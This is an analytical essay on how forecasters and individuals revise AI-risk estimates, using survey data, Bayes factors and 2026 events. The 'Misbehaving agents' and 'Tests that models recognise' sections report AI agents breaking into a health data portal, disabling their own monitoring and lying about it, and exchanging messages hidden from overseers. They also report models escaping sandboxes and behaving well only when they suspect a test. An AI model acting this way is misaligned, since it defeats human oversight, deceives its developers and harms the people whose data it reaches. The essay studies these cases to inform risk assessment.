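In this order, his new view of AI itself adds just under 2 of the 14 percentage points. If it came first, while the old correction still applied, it would add only 0.4. The average of the two orders, which is the Shapley value, attributes about 8% of the rise to the changed view of AI and 92% to the changed correction.

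Evidence played some part in the change to the correction. Robins had told Shapira in 2025 that he would weaken the factor for developers if people inside the companies began to signal worry. They had done so by August 2026, when more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government to help pace progress. But he also called his old trust in officials naive, which could have been true regardless of what happened in 2026.

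The way he averaged matters more than either. Robins mentions that he could have adjusted logarithmically instead. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, with the same 60% weight, gives 4.9%, so he would have reported a modest rise from 3.4% with the same beliefs about AI and superforecasters. The two numbers he averaged also describe different outcomes, since the superforecasters were estimating the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, and his own list includes dooms in which fewer people die.

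### Concerned and sceptical forecasters

Forecasters in organised studies have moved much less than Robins. Discussion in the XPT changed few minds, so the Forecasting Research Institute tried a smaller and more intensive exchange in April and May 2023, between 11 experts who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither side moved much. Rosenberg (2025) later published the study as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

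The question counted only extinction or a collapse in which world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for a million years. Lukas Finnveden, commenting on Robins's first post, pointed out that an AI could seize all power and still let more than a million people live. That would be an existential catastrophe in the usual sense, but it might not count in the study. Peter Wildeford, who had taken part, remembered the question as being about literal extinction. He put his own p(doom) at 20% to 30% and his probability of extinction below 5%, and said many of the sceptics had expected AI to be enormously important without expecting it to kill everyone.

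Some of the disagreement was also about timing. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. Hadshar reports that in the survey after the XPT, superforecasters who assumed that AI could replace all human labour by 2070 put the chance of extinction at 1% by 2100 but 3% by 2200, while the AI experts' figure rose only from 6% to 7%. If someone expects the danger in a later century, unexpectedly fast progress is a reason to expect it sooner, which can raise their estimate for 2100 even if their view of the eventual danger stays the same.

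### Which events would change minds

If argument does little to change estimates, events might do more. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to build simplified networks of forecasting questions in which the answer to each would change the estimate of a final outcome. According to Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalist forecasters took part between May 2022 and October 2023. The final question was whether AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. Questions about nearer events included whether revenue from deep learning would double every two years until 2030, and whether anyone would shut down an AI system by 2050 because it had sought power.

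A question is informative if people expect its answer to change their estimate, which is the expected movement described in the previous section. Suppose someone at 3% is considering two events. The first has a 10% chance of happening, and would take them to 12% if it happened and 2% if it didn't. The second is equally likely to take them to 4% or 2%. The expected squared change is 0.0009 for the first and 0.0001 for the second, so the first is nine times as informative. But there is a 90% chance that the first event won't happen, and then the person's estimate will fall by only one percentage point. People can therefore follow a list of good indicators for years and barely change their estimates, without being stubborn.

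The list also shows how hard it is to write such questions in advance. In 2026 an AI agent weakened the system that monitored it, which seems close to what the question about power-seeking was meant to cover. People now disagree about whether the agent sought power or was only too eager to finish its task.

### Forecasts that have come due

Although experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on the XPT questions resolved by mid-2025, both had expected slower progress in AI than took place. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened:

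| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four results aren't independent, because faster progress than expected would produce all of them. Treated as a single surprise, they are about 2.5 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters', which is the ratio of the average probabilities. Treating them as independent would raise that factor to about 65. The smaller factor is still a good reason to prefer the experts on the speed of AI progress. But the experts also expected more progress than the superforecasters did in green hydrogen and in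 capturing carbon dioxide from the air, and on those questions their forecasts were less accurate. Perhaps experts tend to expect a lot of progress in their own fields, and in AI that expectation happened to be right.

Most forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026 and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies expected slightly faster progress than occurred, and anyone who had expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well.

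None of this settles how dangerous the systems are. When the superforecasters in the survey after the XPT assumed that AI could replace all human labour by 2070, their estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 rose only about fourfold, so becoming certain of that much progress should not raise it by more than that. A larger increase would require evidence about what such systems do.

### Estimates in 2026

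The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. One survey repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' probability that AI will be the technology of the century rose from 38% to 53% in about a year. The question was about how important AI will be, not whether it will do harm.

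The panel answered questions about catastrophe between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI is no more than a capable assistant by 2030, and in the rapid-progress one, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The institute also runs the AI forecasters that Harford described, four leading models whose forecasts it published in September in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). All the figures below are medians for an AI catastrophe that kills about a tenth of humanity or more.

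| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Panel superforecasters, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Panel experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Panel experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Panel experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

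The superforecasters' figure for 2100 has hardly changed in four years, despite the surprises in that time. Their figure for 2030 is ten times as high, although much less time remains, but it is still only one in a thousand. The experts' figure for 2030 is almost the same as in 2022, while their figures for 2050 and 2100 are less than half as high. The new panel consists of different people, and many of the XPT's experts came from circles where concern about AI is common, so the lower figures don't show that experts have become less worried.

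The scenarios are more useful because they show how the experts' estimates should change with evidence about the speed of progress. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, an overall 5% by 2100 would imply that the experts thought rapid progress about 38% likely (0.38 × 10% + 0.62 × 2% is about 5%). The figures for 2030 and 2050 imply about 25%. An expert who has since become convinced that progress will be rapid should, by their own answers, have roughly doubled their estimate for 2100. An expert who hasn't done so either doesn't think the evidence supports the rapid scenario or no longer accepts the answers they gave in June.

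The AI models also estimated how their forecasts would change with new evidence. When each model assumed that capabilities six months later would be at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the estimate of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. The four models' forecasts for 2050 range from 1.5% to 7.5%. Their median is three times the experts' figure, but it is unclear how much independent information it contains, since the models look up what others have published.

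### Misbehaving agents

By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes an OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian health-insurance data portal in June. The prime minister called the direct effects minor. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) covers two further cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

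These cases are evidence that agents will sometimes exceed their instructions in ways their developer neither intended nor immediately noticed, but they don't reliably show how often this happens. Nobody outside the company knows how many tasks the agents carried out, and a developer that looks harder or is more honest will publish more cases. If one company reports nineteen cases and another reports none, the second might have safer agents or worse records.

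Such a case is also only indirect evidence for a p(doom). Cosmos Institute separates proximate estimates, such as how often models deceive their users under given conditions, from the ultimate estimate that AI wipes out humanity. Observed failures bear directly on proximate estimates. To use them for the ultimate estimate, people must judge how much more likely the failure is in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that is not, and that judgment depends largely on their assumptions.

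Suppose two people both put the risk at 10% when they read about the agent that weakened its monitoring. One raises their estimate, because they expect small failures to come before large ones and think developers in a safe world would have trained such behaviour away. The other lowers theirs, because they expect truly dangerous systems to hide until they can win, and think a clumsy, visible failure is more typical of a world in which people get warnings and fix the problem.

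| Assumption | Chance of such a case if catastrophe is coming | Chance if it is not | Bayes factor | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small failures come before large ones | 60% | 20% | 3 | 25% |
| Dangerous systems hide, and failures serve as warnings | 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 5.3% |

The numbers are invented, but neither person is being unreasonable. They started with the same estimate of the risk and agree about what happened, yet their estimates now differ almost fivefold. Further incidents of the same kind would widen the gap.

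Robins's second post contains both readings. AI systems had broken into other organisations' databases and sent each other messages that their human overseers could not see, while admitting that such actions were wrong. This made him less confident that intelligence brings moral goodness. But he also noticed that incidents had appeared gradually and that companies and officials had reacted, so he raised the chance that people would stop a misaligned AI from 20% to 30%. That change alone reduces any risk that depends on people failing to stop it by an eighth. He also doubled, from about 7% to 15%, the probability of a future in which humanity comes close to doom and then pulls back. Partly because these effects offset each other, his uncorrected estimate rose by less than 5 percentage points over a dramatic year.

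Later events could show which of the two readings of an incident is better. If developers find the cause and later models stop showing the behaviour in ordinary use, the incident looks like a useful warning. If the behaviour returns in a subtler form, that supports the person who moved to 25%. Improvement in tests is harder to interpret than improvement in ordinary use.

### Tests that models recognise

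In November 2026 Anthropic reported on its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, which it had tested in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Its outputs also expressed suspicion that it was being tested more often than those of other recent Claude models did. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

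A model that behaves well because it suspects a test gives little information about how it will behave otherwise. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a model is secretly misaligned. An aligned model never misbehaves in your scenarios, while a misaligned one misbehaves in a tenth of those it believes are real and never when it suspects a test. You run 20 scenarios and see no misbehaviour.

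If a misaligned model never suspects a test, it would pass all 20 scenarios with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12%. The Bayes factor is then 0.12, and your estimate that the model is misaligned falls from 20% to 3%. If a misaligned model suspects a test in 96% of scenarios, it misbehaves in only 0.4% of them and passes all 20 with probability 0.996²⁰, or 92%. Your estimate then falls only to 18.8%, and you would need more than 500 scenarios to bring it down to 3%. If a misaligned model suspected a test in every scenario, passing any number of them would not lower your estimate.

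The same reasoning applies to the fall from 39% to 3.1%. If Mythos 5 never suspected the sandbox tests, and its successor had the same habits but behaved well whenever it suspected one, the successor would score 3.1% if it suspected a test in 92% of scenarios. So recognizing tests could in principle explain the whole improvement. But Claude Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model, scored 3.3% although it voiced suspicion less often. That makes a real improvement more likely, unless Opus 5.5 suspected tests without mentioning it.

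A model may suspect that it is being tested without changing its behaviour, just as a driver who notices a speed camera may have been keeping to the limit anyway. The most direct check is to compare the model's behaviour when it does and does not suspect a test, or to make it less suspicious and see whether it behaves worse. Without such a comparison, good test results should lower people's risk estimates only slightly. The model's suspicion alone should not raise those estimates much, since a capable and well-aligned model would also recognise an artificial scenario.

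Bad behaviour is also hard to interpret when a system recognises that it is being tested. A system hiding its aims would be careful then, so misbehaviour is better evidence of confusion or carelessness than of a hidden plan. Cases from ordinary use, such as the breach of the Australian portal, avoid this problem, which is a reason to give them more weight than their small number alone would justify.

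### Evidence on misuse

The clearest recent change in an estimate of misuse risk came from a fact the forecasters had not known. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic that kills more than 100,000. The median expert put the chance at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if an AI model could match a team of top virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most experts did not expect a model to do this before 2030, but tests during the study indicated that one already had.

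An expert who accepted that result should have raised their yearly estimate from 0.3% to 1.5% without any new argument, because they had already estimated what the risk would be in that case. Over ten years, this raises the chance of such an epidemic from about 3% to 14%. The experts thought that screening orders for synthetic DNA and strengthening safeguards on the models could bring the yearly risk back to about 0.4%, so most of the rise depends on what governments and companies do.

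Experts and superforecasters disagree widely about extinction, but the institute's chief executive said in a discussion of *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty* that they have agreed fairly well on this subject, and on AI and cybersecurity. Perhaps they agree because these questions concern the next few years and capabilities that can be tested. The fivefold rise applies to an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, which is very far from an existential catastrophe, and the study gives no reason to think that the chance of killing everyone rose by the same factor.

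The Forecasting Research Institute notes that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. AI may not have caused most of that increase. The institute's expert panel expects losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The rapid-progress figure is about 50% higher, a much smaller difference than the fivefold one the panel expects for catastrophes.

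Other surveys are hard to use for dividing the risk among its sources. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk, and they gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), the top category, at 21.5%, was AI with dangerous capabilities, which combines weapons development and cyber offence with deception and misalignment. The estimate therefore doesn't separate misuse from loss of control.

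The totals also look too high. In that survey, a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm to civilisation. If 18 such risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of striking within five years, the chance of at least one striking would be 85%. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of an AI-driven event that kills as few as 50 people or costs $100 billion by 2031 at no more than one in four. Overlap between the categories and the vagueness of "intangible harm" could explain part of the gap. The rest seems to come from judging a long list of risks one at a time.

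### Evidence on power concentration

Evidence on power concentration is thinner. The panel's experts expect the number of authoritarian states among the world's ten largest economies to stay at about two, China and Russia, until 2040. If AI progress is rapid, they give a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight, all democracies, will become authoritarian. This is a large increase, and it fits the argument that AI gives rulers better tools for surveillance and repression. But a country can become authoritarian and recover, and the forecast does not cover whether AI would make such a regime permanent.

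In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, almost all respondents, who work on foreign policy, agreed that AI companies are already gaining power relative to governments. This is relevant to the risk of a coup led from inside a company, although a company can become very influential without anyone in it being able to rule.

Governments have also begun to decide who may use the most capable systems. On 12 June 2026, two days after the panel's survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension is a reason to lower estimates of the risk from misuse, because it shows that a state will act quickly on a dangerous capability. It is also a reason to raise estimates of the risk from coups, because it shows that a few officials can reserve such a capability for one country. How far each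 estimate should move depends on who still has access and who supervises them.

There is more published evidence of misalignment than of attempts to concentrate power, partly because disobedience is easier to see than secret loyalty. OpenAI can publish a case in which an agent disobeyed, but an agent with a secret loyalty would obey, and the people who installed the loyalty would not disclose it. A year with 19 published cases of disobedience and none of secret loyalty is therefore about what one would expect whether or not anyone was trying to build secretly loyal agents. The lack of cases should lower estimates of the risk from power concentration very little, just as good behaviour in a test the model recognises should do little to lower estimates of the risk from misalignment.

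### What this does to the shares

The events of 2026 are most often cited as evidence about loss of control, so its share of the risk might seem to have grown. In the earlier example, someone who thought alignment equally likely to be hard or easy gave 21 percentage points to takeover and 10 to a power grab. We can add 3 points for misuse and ignore any overlap. We can also assume, though all three factors are guesses, that the incidents are twice as likely if alignment is hard as if it is easy, that the results on biology double the risk from misuse, and that the evidence about governments and companies raises the risk of a power grab by half.

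| Evidence taken into account | Takeover | Power grab | Misuse | Total | Takeover's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 10 | 3 | 34 | 62% |
| Incidents | 27.3 | 8.3 | 3 | 38.7 | 71% |
| Incidents and biology | 27.3 | 8.3 | 6 | 41.7 | 66% |
| All three | 27.3 | 12.5 | 6 | 45.8 | 60% |

All figures except the shares are percentage points of risk.

Considering only the incidents raises takeover's share from 62% to 71%, while considering all the evidence lowers it from 62% to 60% and raises the total risk by a third. Under the opposite reading of the incidents, with a Bayes factor of 0.5, takeover would fall to 14.7 points and its share, with the other evidence included, to about 38%. How someone reads the incidents therefore affects the division far more than the evidence on biology or governments does.

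Evidence of fast progress barely changes the ratio between takeover and power grabs, since both need very capable systems, but it raises AI's share of the risk from all causes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert attributed about 30% of the risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI if progress is slow, and 67% if it is rapid. Some respondents who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. On that view, a nuclear war or a pandemic in 2060 would count as an AI catastrophe almost by default, and AI's share would rise even if the chance of dying in either stayed the same.

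Researchers' opinions have also shifted, but this doesn't help divide the risk among its sources. More than half of the AI researchers in a survey reported by Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, favour slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. A researcher could want that because they fear takeover, bioweapons or dictatorship, since a slower pace would give people more time to deal with any of them.
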